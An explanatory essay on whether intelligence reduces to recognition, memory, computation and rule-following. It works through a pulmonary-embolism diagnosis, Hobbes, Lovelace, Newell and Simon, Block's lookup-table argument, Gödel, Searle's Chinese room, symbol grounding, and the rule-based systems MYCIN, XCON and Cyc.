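# Whether intelligence reduces to recognition, memory, computation and rule-based decision making

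## What does it mean to say that intelligence is recognition, memory, computation and rules?

Intelligence is the capacity people use to reason, plan, solve problems and learn. An old and still popular view, the narrow conception of intelligence, holds that it consists entirely of recognising situations, remembering, computing and following rules. The view matters for judging machines because computers do all four well. Some people infer from this that computers are already intelligent or soon will be, while others infer that real intelligence must be something else, which machines lack.

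### A diagnosis taken apart

A woman comes to an emergency department short of breath. Her chest hurts when she breathes in, her pulse is 110, and she had a knee operation three weeks ago. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in a lung artery.

Doctors quickly come to suspect a disease by using what medical educators call illness scripts, which are organised knowledge about how a disease usually shows itself. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* describes how early cues from the patient automatically bring one or more scripts to mind. This is an example of recognition, which means classifying a present situation by its likeness to past ones and so calling up a response.

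Memory, which means keeping information and getting it back, supplies what recognition matches against. Long-term memory holds the scripts for years, while working memory holds the pulse, the pain and the operation for the seconds in which the doctor uses them. Greengrass (2026), in *Transforming clinical reasoning*, puts the capacity of working memory at about four or five items, which fade within 10 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them. Much of a good diagnostician's advantage seems to lie in long-term memory. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, researchers who compared experts with novices concluded that the difference lay in knowledge rather than in any particular thinking process. That knowledge may take the form of typical cases, remembered patients or scripts.

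The doctor then calculates a score. Computation means transforming information by a definite procedure or, in the narrower everyday sense, calculating. Here the procedure is the Wells score, a table of points in the blood clot guidance from NICE, which issues clinical guidelines for England. This patient gets 1.5 points for a heart rate above 100 and another 1.5 for surgery in the previous four weeks, for a total of 3. An embolism is classed as "likely" above 4 points and "unlikely" at 4 or fewer.

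Each verdict leads to a different action. For a stable patient in the "unlikely" group, BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, recommends a blood test called D-dimer, and a normal result safely excludes a clot. For a patient in the "likely" group, the doctor starts anticoagulant drugs and arranges a scan. Rule-based decision making means choosing actions this way, by explicit statements of the form "if this condition holds, do that".

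So far the four operations cover the case. But the table also gives 3 points if the doctor judges an embolism more likely than any other diagnosis, and it has no rule for making that judgement. With those points, the same woman scores 6, crosses the threshold and goes for a scan. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, a 2026 review, describes this item as a notable limitation of the score because two doctors may answer it differently.

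A defender of the narrow conception will call that judgement a subtler kind of recognition, because the doctor has seen many breathless patients and this one resembles the ones with clots. A critic will answer that the doctor did more than notice a resemblance. Perhaps she asked what pneumonia would look like in this patient, found that it would probably bring a fever, and checked for one. That is closer to search, which means working out the consequences of several possible steps before choosing one. But search may not need a fifth ingredient, since a system can search by computing a candidate, storing it, testing it against a rule and moving on to the next.

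Psychologists describe diagnosis in terms fairly close to the narrow conception. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* describes the dominant account as a dual-process theory, in which fast, automatic, associative thinking works alongside slow, conscious, rule-based thinking. Greengrass also lists causal reasoning, and the two sides dispute questions such as whether that is a separate ability or a product of the others.

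### Old cases and new ones

Memorisation is success that depends on having stored the particular case or a near copy of it. The doctor relies on it when repeating what worked last week for this exact combination of findings. The extreme case is a lookup table, which lists an output for every possible input, so that nothing has to be worked out. The Wells score has seven yes-or-no lines, which allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so a card with 128 rows could replace the addition. With twenty more yes-or-no findings, the card would need 2²⁷ rows, about 134 million. Lookup tables fail in practice mostly because they grow this quickly, and anything that handles many possible inputs has to work out at least some of its answers.

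Generalisation is success on cases that differ from those used in learning, and it comes in degrees. A doctor has to generalise much further from earlier patients to work out what is wrong in the first weeks of an unknown epidemic than to diagnose a clot in a new patient. Psychologists make a related distinction in human ability between crystallized intelligence, the ability to use learned knowledge and skills, and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems for which learned knowledge is little help.

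Some researchers reserve the word "intelligence" for the ability to solve new problems. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define human intelligence as a person's greatest capacity to achieve novel goals through perception and thought. They call skill at familiar tasks achievement or expertise. Their definition of machine intelligence is the same, except that it replaces perception and thought with computational algorithms, meaning any set of rules or procedures a computer uses to solve a problem. Under this definition, a machine that works only by following procedures must still deal with new problems to count as intelligent.

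Most of these machines are neural networks, and programmers do not write their rules by hand. A neural network consists of many simple arithmetical units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result to later units. Developers train the network by showing it many examples and adjusting the weights to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

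A forward pass is one run of such a network from input to output, with no repeated deliberation. A language model makes one forward pass for each piece of text it adds, and the next pass takes in everything written so far. A model's chain of thought is the intermediate text it writes before its answer. Because the model can build on that text, it can spread a problem over many passes, much as a doctor can write down a score of 3 and come back to it.

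### From reckoning to symbol systems

The idea that thinking is a kind of calculation is much older than computers. In "Of Reason and Science", the fifth chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) wrote that reason "is nothing but reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting the consequences of names. He said that logicians add two names to make an affirmation, two affirmations to make a syllogism, and many syllogisms to make a demonstration, and that lawyers add laws to facts to find what is right or wrong in someone's actions.

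Hobbes reduced only reasoning to a procedure, a narrower claim than people sometimes attribute to him. He thought that sense and memory are born with us, and that prudence, or good practical judgement about particular cases, comes from experience. He even preferred natural prudence to bad reasoning from false general rules, and he thought it a sign of folly to abandon one's own judgement for general sentences read in books. His account of reasoning therefore leaves out much of what we now call intelligence.

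Ada Lovelace's notes of 1843 describe the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to do. Writers have quoted the remark ever since as a verdict on computers in general.

In context, Lovelace's remark is more careful than that. She wanted to head off exaggerated ideas of the engine, but she also warned against undervaluing a new thing because it has disappointed people. She expected the engine to produce results that nobody had worked out before, since a person needed to know the series of operations but did not need to have solved the formula already. In a passage that Boston (2001) reproduces in *Lady Lovelace*, she even supposed that the engine might compose elaborate music, if someone could express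 the relations of harmony in a form it could work on. But she denied that the engine could come up with a procedure nobody had given it. Even that point is harder to apply to trained networks, because their developers specify the training, but nobody writes the resulting procedure and often nobody can state it.

The boldest version of the idea is the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Newell and Simon (1975), two founders of AI research, proposed in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a lecture printed in 1976. It holds that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for "general intelligent action". Such a system is a machine that holds physical patterns, called symbols, combines them into larger expressions, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression must also be able to stand for an object, meaning that the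 system can use the expression to affect the object or can behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions must stand for processes that the system can carry out. An ordinary programmable computer comes very close to this description.

Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that any system with general intelligence, people included, would prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. They used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised further to show general intelligence. This does not make every computer intelligent as it stands, because something still has to supply that organisation. They took general intelligent action to have the same scope as human action, meaning that in any real situation the system behaves in ways that suit its ends and adapt to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

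They also said that such a system solves problems by search. On their account, having a problem means having a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. In chess the test is easy, since anyone who knows the rules can spot checkmate, but there is no known way to generate only winning moves. Players therefore generate possible moves and judge them by rough, fallible measures, and a system with limited time shows its intelligence in what it chooses to try next. Simon later argued that skilled people often make that choice by recognition. The two men left open how a system frames a new problem so that there is something to search through.

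They presented all this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false, and the rule-based programs of the following decades gave critics plenty of material for arguments against it.

### Book learning and quick sums

Outside universities, a cruder version of the narrow conception equates intelligence with book learning and fast arithmetic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained about it in his 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote that many people who hear the word "intelligence" think of "booksmarts", picturing a chess grandmaster who can't get a date or a professor who would be helpless outside academia. They then say that succeeding at work takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". His own archetype of intelligence is the human being. He argued that people used the same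 brain that does sums to cure smallpox and land on the Moon, through a power to "search paths through the great web of causality" that is sometimes called creativity.

The brain also controls breathing, which nobody counts as intelligence, so the fact that charisma comes from the brain does not settle whether the word "intelligence" covers it. In *What Intelligence Tests Miss*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich wants to limit the word to the mental abilities that intelligence tests measure and to treat rationality as separate. He argues that calling every good feature of a car "horsepower" would only make people more obsessed with horsepower.

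I also doubt that many people hold the crude version once they stop to think. Gignac and Szodorai cite a definition signed by 52 professors, in which intelligence covers reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. They report that laypeople's ideas generally agree with definitions like this one. But Yudkowsky was describing a reflexive thought in the first half-second, which people can still have after accepting a better definition. I suspect the trouble comes mostly from this reflex, since someone who would never define intelligence as fast arithmetic may still picture a very intelligent machine as a very fast calculator.

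He objected to a low estimate of what a symbol system could achieve. His complaint is mostly compatible with the narrow conception, since searching paths through causality is close to what Newell and Simon thought such a system does.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Intelligence reduces to these operations" can mean at least three things, and people arguing about AI can switch from one meaning to another within a sentence.

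The composition claim is that every intelligent act consists of recognition, memory, computation and rule-following. The sufficiency claim is that enough of these operations, arranged in the right way, would give all of intelligence. The ceiling claim is that a system made of these operations can do only what clerks, calculators and quiz champions do. When Newell and Simon call physical symbol systems "necessary" and "sufficient" for general intelligent action, they make versions of the composition and sufficiency claims, respectively. The popular reading of Lovelace is a ceiling claim.

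The ceiling claim, which is behind "it's only pattern matching", does not follow from the composition claim, because a whole can do things that none of its parts can do. Newell and Simon mention the cell doctrine in biology, which holds that all living organisms consist of cells. A cat can climb a tree, though none of its cells can. Similarly, a chess program consists of instructions such as "add these two numbers" and "if this number is larger, go to that line", none of which can play chess.

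A whole sometimes does share the properties of its parts. A wall of red bricks is red, and a pile of heavy stones is heavy. So the cat example shows only that the ceiling claim needs its own evidence, not that it is false. The ceiling claim is also hard to reconcile with the sufficiency claim. If enough of the four operations would give all of intelligence, then a system made of them can go as far as intelligence goes, and both claims can hold only if intelligence is nothing more than the clerk's work. People who say that intelligence is just recognition and rules, and also that machines with recognition and rules can never be intelligent, have to give up one of those claims.

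The composition claim is hardly in dispute for digital computers, because engineers built them from arithmetic, storage and conditional instructions. The most capable language model and a pocket calculator both run on these operations, so we can't infer what either will be able to do from the fact that it "only computes".

A machine that solved a kind of problem beyond clerks, calculators and quiz champions would refute the ceiling claim. Such a counterexample is hard to establish because the machine may have memorised the solution. A model can reproduce a published proof, however impressive, by recall alone, as a quiz champion would, but proving something new by a route absent from its training data takes more than recall. Tests of the ceiling claim therefore have to separate generalisation from memorisation.

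The sufficiency claim is easier to support than to refute. Newell and Simon's method was to pick a task that calls for intelligence, build a program for it, and see whether the program could do it. A program that could do the full range of tasks humans can do would come close to settling the matter. Failure shows only that the particular arrangement was wrong or too small, although decades of failure at the same point would give reason to doubt that a good arrangement exists or that anyone will find it.

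Testing the composition claim in people requires evidence about the mental processes behind their behaviour. Newell and Simon had people think aloud while they solved problems, then wrote programs that went through the same steps. Patients who lose one ability and keep another provide different evidence, because they show which operations can work separately. A step in an intelligent act that belonged to none of the four would count against the claim. Whether anyone could ever find such a step depends on how broadly "computation" is defined. If it means calculating, counterexamples are everywhere, since nobody recognises a friend's face by doing sums in the ordinary sense. If it means any transformation of information by a definite procedure, it may cover whatever a brain does, and it becomes hard to say what would count as a counterexample.

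## If everything a mind does is computation, does the claim say anything?

When "computation" has its broad meaning, the composition claim may be safe from counterexamples only because it tells us nothing about minds.

The broad meaning goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 analysed what a person does when calculating by rote with pencil and paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes the imaginary device he used, now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into cells, a scanner that reads one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the scanner determine whether the machine writes a symbol, erases one, or moves one cell left or right, and whether it changes state.

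Turing argued that his machines can carry out every procedure on symbols that a person can carry out mechanically, and almost everyone since has agreed. He also proved that one "universal" machine can imitate any other if given a description of it as input. An ordinary laptop is nearly a universal machine, but its memory can run out.

The computational theory of mind holds that the mind is a computing system. In *Computational Theory of Mind*, Colombo (2026) calls it the main paradigm in cognitive science but describes it as a cluster of positions. Its supporters mean it literally. They think reasoning, deciding and perceiving are transformations of information, which neurons carry out in people and silicon chips might carry out elsewhere. They needn't think the brain resembles a laptop or that anyone could program it.

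### How to make a wall run a word processor

Over a minute, the molecules in a wall pass through a long series of states. Someone could match those states, in order, to the steps a word processor goes through in the same minute, and say that each state stands for the matching step. By that standard, the wall runs the word processor. With different labels, it runs a chess program or a brain's computations. Colombo says this problem threatens to trivialise the theory, since even buckets of water would compute. The claim that the mind computes would then be true, but it would not distinguish a mind from a bucket of water.

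To get a chess move out of the wall, the person with the list would have to find the move herself and then assign it to whatever state the wall happened to reach. Philosophers have therefore looked for stricter definitions of computing. On semantic accounts, a system computes only if it manipulates representations, which are internal states that stand for something. On mechanistic accounts, a computing system's parts are organised so that they can manipulate some physical property by a step-by-step procedure. If the brain computes in the mechanistic sense, one of its biological functions is to change something like the rate or timing of nerve impulses according to an algorithm. Neuroscientists could discover that it has no such function.

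These definitions exclude the wall but still include pocket calculators. The broad claim also rules out very little behaviour. Turing showed that no machine of his kind can solve certain well-defined problems, such as telling, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A person who could always solve them would refute the claim, but nobody has shown any sign of being able to. So the claim that the mind computes has some content, but not enough to explain how a mathematician differs from a calculator.

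### Filling in the procedure

The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to say more than that a mind computes. In 1982 he distinguished three levels at which to explain an information-processing system, which *Marr's Three Levels* (1991) lists as the computational, the algorithmic and the implementational. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the procedure it uses and how it represents information. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

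Someone who knows only that a cash register "computes" doesn't know what it computes, why, by what procedure or with what hardware. The register, one of Marr's examples, adds prices. Addition suits shopping because the order in which a customer puts down the goods shouldn't change the bill. The register may represent numbers in decimal or binary form, and each form needs its own procedure for carrying digits. Either procedure may run on cogwheels or transistors.

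Claims at the algorithmic level are the easiest to test in people. Suppose one child adds 3 and 5 by starting at 5 and counting up three, while another remembers that the answer is 8. Both compute the same sum. But the first child should take longer to add 6 and 7, because she has to count up six instead of three, while the second child need not take any longer. The time a task takes, the memory it uses and the errors people make are therefore evidence about which procedure they are using.

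The main dispute among supporters of the computational theory is also about procedures and representations, and the two sides expect different things of the mind. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher, argued that thought uses symbols that combine like words in a sentence. This would explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, since both thoughts use the same symbols in different places. Connectionists hold that the mind works more like a neural network and represents things by patterns of activity spread over many units. They have to explain the link between the two thoughts differently, but they have less trouble fitting their theory to the brain.

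*Marr's Three Levels* finds the three-way division promising but misleading, and real systems may not divide neatly. The division is still useful for judging the narrow conception, because it shows that "intelligence is just computation" leaves out the procedure, the representation and the resources required.

### A conversation stored on tape

The importance of the procedure is clearest in a thought experiment about a machine with almost no procedure. In 1950, Turing proposed replacing the question of whether a machine can think with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass an hour-long version of this test without any intelligence of its own.

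Block notes that only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in an hour. He imagines a large team of programmers who pick out every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense, and record them all on tape. The judge types sentence A. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, chooses one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this for the hour and never says anything foolish. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because everything clever in its replies, including any good pun, came from the programmers.

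Block supports this with the case of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We would stop admiring his chess once we found out, though none of his moves were bad. Block infers that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a critique of Block, disputes this and argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes.

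Such a machine could never exist in our universe. Language models divide text into word pieces, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces is typical of earlier models. A table with an entry for every conversation of 100 pieces, or about 75 English words, would need

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰ entries.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could hold one entry, the table would fill 10³⁹⁰ universes.

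Most of those entries would be gibberish, and a cleverer design could leave them out, but too many would remain. Block makes the admittedly arbitrary assumptions that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He also describes a version that stores only one reply to each remark. If the judge supplies 50 of the 100 sentences, it would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

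Block replies that his argument needs only a machine that is logically possible. This is fair, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to defeat a definition. But the machine's physical impossibility matters for questions about real machines. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) concludes that the mind is not a lookup table, because people can hold these conversations and no lookup table that fits in the universe can. The same goes for any real machine that can converse sensibly on any subject.

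### Making the table smaller

For addition, a method has to replace the table, because a table of the sums of all pairs of 20-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰ rows. A schoolchild can add the same numbers with a 100-row table of single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. A child can remember the method because it uses the way the rows of the big table are related. Anyone who understands that relation can fill in rows that nobody has ever looked at, which is a very pure form of generalisation.

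Almost no tables can be shrunk like this, because there are vastly more possible tables than short programs. If someone filled in Block's table by rolling dice, nobody could store it in much less space. Sensible replies can be stored in less space because they depend on things that recur, such as grammar, arithmetic, facts about the world and what the other person wants. A program small enough to run has to use these regularities, and finding them looks much more like what we ordinarily call intelligence than searching a tape does.

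GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, or about 10¹¹, and could respond to any of the 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences, so it had no stored row for nearly all of them. That isn't evidence of much intelligence by itself, because a tiny program can also respond to every sequence if the responses needn't be good. Block discusses a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about two hundred lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for words such as "father" and answering with stock phrases. Some people liked talking to it, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed. But it rarely fooled people for long if they set out to test it.

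We can learn much from a program's size only if the program is both small and good at a wide range of tasks. Even then, it might work by storing many cases and adapting the nearest one, and we have to measure a given model to find out how much of its success comes from that.

Building on a remark by Newell and Simon, Block considers defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without letting the amount of search explode. He replies that this definition concedes his main point, since it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. He also thinks it is unclear. If intelligence requires avoiding the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because human thinking may only postpone it for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, some trimmed version of his machine might qualify.

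He then imagines a computer that predicts your every response by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. He thinks this computer would not be intelligent either, although it could control a robot that behaved exactly as you would. Others may feel that such a computer would contain a thinking person. On either view, the robot could do anything you could.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

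Block's table also bears on whether computers could reproduce all human behaviour. A person lives for a limited time and, if the senses have limited precision, can meet only finitely many sequences of experiences. An enormous table could therefore list what that person would do in response to each one. A computer with enough memory could use the table, so no human performance is strictly uncomputable. Anyone who thinks computers can't match people has to argue that doing so would take too many resources, or that performance isn't what matters.

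The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, tried to use mathematics to find a limit on computation. They relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem about formal systems, which consist of fixed axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any formal system F that includes enough arithmetic, Gödel constructed a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that it proves G, which contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is true.

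Suppose that a mathematician's mind is a computer, and that F contains all the mathematics she can prove. She can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, but F can't prove G. Lucas and Penrose argued that she can do this for any F, and concluded that her mind is not a computer.

The best reply is that she knows G is true only if she knows that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning gives her "if F is consistent, then G", and F can prove that as well. A consistent F can't prove its own consistency, but the argument assumes that she can be sure of hers. Mathematicians have been wrong about the consistency of their own systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it. If a computer can make mistakes and assume its own consistency without proof, as people do, Gödel's theorem no longer distinguishes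 people from computers. Penrose answered his critics at length in 1994, but most remained unconvinced.

This argument is about capability, since it implies that computers will fall short of mathematicians at mathematics. If it worked, it would be strong evidence against the sufficiency claim. One could instead argue that a computer would need astronomical resources to match a mathematician, but nobody has proved this.

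### The man in the Chinese room

John Searle's argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) accepts that a machine can give the answers a person would. He was responding to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When people are asked whether he ate the hamburger, they say no, even though that isn't in the story. Schank's program was built to give the same sort of answer.

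Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to others, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are stories and questions, and the symbols he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is running the program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He is arguing against "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He does not object to "weak AI", which uses computers as tools for studying the mind.

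According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules and paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rules and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, took up this version in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), calling the man Mr Hyde and the process in his head Dr Jekyll. McCarthy agreed that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but argued that Jekyll does, provided it meets certain other conditions for understanding.

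McCarthy's reply shows that Searle can't conclude that the system lacks understanding just because the man does. It doesn't show that the system understands, and Searle complains that his opponents assume this without argument. Imagining a man with a rulebook also makes the process seem much simpler than it is. GPT-3 needed roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each word piece. A man doing one operation per second would spend about 11,000 years on a single piece, so our intuitions about whether such a process could produce understanding may be unreliable. Searle would answer that no number of such steps adds understanding.

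The capabilities of Searle's room don't depend on which side is right. Searle stipulates that its answers are as good as a native speaker's, so a fast enough room could translate a contract or persuade someone to hand over their savings.

### Words that lead only to other words

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, turned Searle's worry into a problem engineers can work on. In 1990 he asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each word is defined only by more words, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. This illustrates the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols can mean something to the system itself when their meaning seems to come from the people who interpret them.

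Supporters of the computational theory can partly explain how rules that apply to symbols by their shape can still fit what the symbols mean. A rule that takes us from "A and B" to "A" depends only on the form of the sentences, but it never leads from a truth to a falsehood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* cites John Haugeland's formula that if we take care of the syntax, the meaning will take care of itself. This explains why true premises lead to true conclusions, but it doesn't explain what connects the word "horse" with horses.

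Harnad's answer was to connect the basic symbols to the senses. A system that can pick out horses and stripes by sight can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes. He suggested that neural networks might learn to pick them out. So the problem affects systems that have only symbols, and a computer with a camera may avoid it. Searle rejected a similar proposal, arguing that a camera would just pass more symbols to the man in the room.

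Part of the grounding problem concerns capability. A system that talks fluently about horses but can't find one in a photograph lacks an ability that its developers can test for and try to add. If the system passes every such test, the remaining question is whether the word "horse" means anything to it, which is a question about understanding.

### The whole person

The broadest objection comes from the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), which distinguishes two uses of the word "intelligence". In AI, it says, people understand intelligence functionally and often presume that the mind's activities can be broken down into digital steps that machines can replicate. In human beings, by its account, intelligence belongs to the whole person. It includes step-by-step reasoning and what Thomas Aquinas called intellect, an inward grasp of truth that comes before argument. It grows through life in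 a body and with other people, and it is open to questions about what is true and good. *Antiqua et Nova* therefore holds that human intelligence can't be reduced to acquiring facts or performing tasks, and that AI can perform tasks but can't think.

The Vatican has a moral reason for insisting on this. It holds that human dignity doesn't depend on any ability, and if intelligence is a matter of performing tasks, people may start to value one another by the work they can do. Like Block, the Vatican also objects to Turing's test because it judges intelligence only by responses, not by what produces them.

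A defender of the functional idea can accept nearly all of this as an account of human life and still use "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve problems. The two uses would then conflict less than they seem to. The Vatican acknowledges that AI often rivals or surpasses people in how quickly and skillfully it produces text and images, and that it can propose solutions its programmers didn't foresee.

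Most of the objection therefore concerns what a machine understands, experiences or is worth. A few of its statements concern capability, such as the claim that AI cannot currently replicate moral discernment. If moral discernment means giving sound advice about hard moral choices, people can test the claim by comparing a machine's advice with that of thoughtful people. But a machine could give excellent advice without making any progress towards moral discernment if the term means listening to one's conscience and answering for one's actions.

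## Can intelligent behaviour be written down as rules?

The claim that the mind computes is so broad that it is hard to test. It is easier to test whether intelligence consists of following explicit if-then rules, and from the 1950s onwards AI researchers tested this by writing such rules and running them on computers.

### Four rules and a patient

A rule-based program has three parts, which Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, call the data base, the rules and the interpreter. The data base holds the facts of the current case. Each rule, called a production rule, pairs a condition with an action. The interpreter finds a rule whose condition matches the facts and carries out its action, which usually adds or changes a fact. Then it starts again. If several rules match, the interpreter needs a way to choose between them, such as taking the first on the list.

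MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, used rules like these to recommend antibiotics. It had about 200 of them at first and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes many of them, including these four, which are simplified here:

- If an organism is causing significant disease, it needs treatment.
- If an organism came from a normally sterile part of the body, it is probably significant.
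- If the organism is *Bacteroides*, consider clindamycin (0.99), chloramphenicol (0.99), erythromycin (0.57), tetracycline (0.28) and carbenicillin (0.27).
- If the patient has meningitis, rule out cephalothin, clindamycin, erythromycin, lincomycin and vancomycin.

Suppose a patient has meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, and a laboratory has grown *Bacteroides* from the spinal fluid. MYCIN works backwards from its goal of finding a treatment for any organism that needs one. The first rule can determine whether this organism needs treatment, but only after the program has established whether the organism is significant. The second rule can establish that, but it requires the place the sample came from. No rule supplies this, so the program prints a question and the doctor types the answer. Spinal fluid is normally sterile, so the second rule applies, and then the first.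 The third rule now gives a list of five drugs, and the fourth removes clindamycin and erythromycin. Of the remaining drugs, chloramphenicol ranks highest at 0.99, compared with 0.28 for tetracycline.

None of the four rules contains instructions about when to use it. Two procedures built into MYCIN determine this. One checks a rule's conditions in order. The other finds missing facts, either by calling up rules that could supply them or by asking the doctor.

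### What the rules achieved

One of the first programs of this kind was the Logic Theorist, which Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote to find proofs in elementary symbolic logic. Their paper *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) describes how it searched for proofs using rules of thumb, since trying every possible proof would have taken far too long. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85. These were short proofs in a small field, but nobody had given the program that new proof, which counts against the view that computers can only return what people put into them.

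Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave MYCIN a harder test in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. They took ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each: one from MYCIN, the treatment the patient had received, and one each from five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight experts from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

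The experts rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65% of their judgements, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN's prescriptions would also have worked against the actual organism in all ten cases, which was true of only three of the five specialists. But the best specialist got 50 acceptable ratings out of 80 and MYCIN got 52, and with only ten cases a gap of two ratings means very little. MYCIN seems to have been about as good as the specialists at this task.

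The task began with a written summary of each case. Someone had already examined the patient, noticed the rash or the stiff neck, and decided what was worth recording. The human prescribers worked from the same summaries, so the comparison was fair, but it did not test those earlier steps, which are much harder to put into rules.

XCON, originally named R1, showed that rules could also be commercially useful. From 1980, the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used it to check customers' orders and work out how the 90 or so parts of a computer should fit together. In *R1*, McDermott (1981) explained that his program contained so much knowledge of the task that at each step it "simply recognizes what to do", with little need for search. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University teaching page, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98%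 accuracy, and saved an estimated $25 million a year.

XCON took a lot of work to maintain. Polit, who worked at DEC, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that the program arrived from Carnegie Mellon University with about 750 rules and had 2,500 about four years later. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it themselves. The company later trained new maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, which is about twelve every working day.

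DEC kept bringing out new products, so any description of them would have needed constant revision. But a technician can read the manual for a new disk drive and carry on working, whereas XCON needed a programmer to write the new rules and make sure they didn't interfere with the old ones.

Davis and King thought production rules suited fields where knowledge comes in many fairly independent pieces, such as clinical medicine. They expected trouble in fields with many interacting processes. Common sense seems to be one of those fields, because almost any everyday fact can affect what follows from almost any other.

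### A million facts about everyday life

In the 1980s a computer program diagnosed AI researcher Douglas Lenat's Chevrolet with measles. *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (Stanford Magazine, 2023) says Lenat loved telling this story because it showed what such programs lacked. A program with rules about spots and fevers cannot reject a car as a patient unless someone has also written a rule for that.

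Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down the missing knowledge. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that a hundred person-years of work had produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-written statements about them. One difficulty was that everyday statements are true only by default. For example, people who sit next to each other at work know each other, unless one of them started this morning or they work different shifts, though those shifts may overlap on Wednesdays. A person can usually deal with such complications as they come up, but Cyc's developers had to anticipate them or give the program a general way to handle exceptions.

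Cyc could draw useful conclusions. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing after an organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier. But in 1995 Lenat had hoped for much more over the following ten years. He thought the project was close to being able to support language understanding and machine learning.

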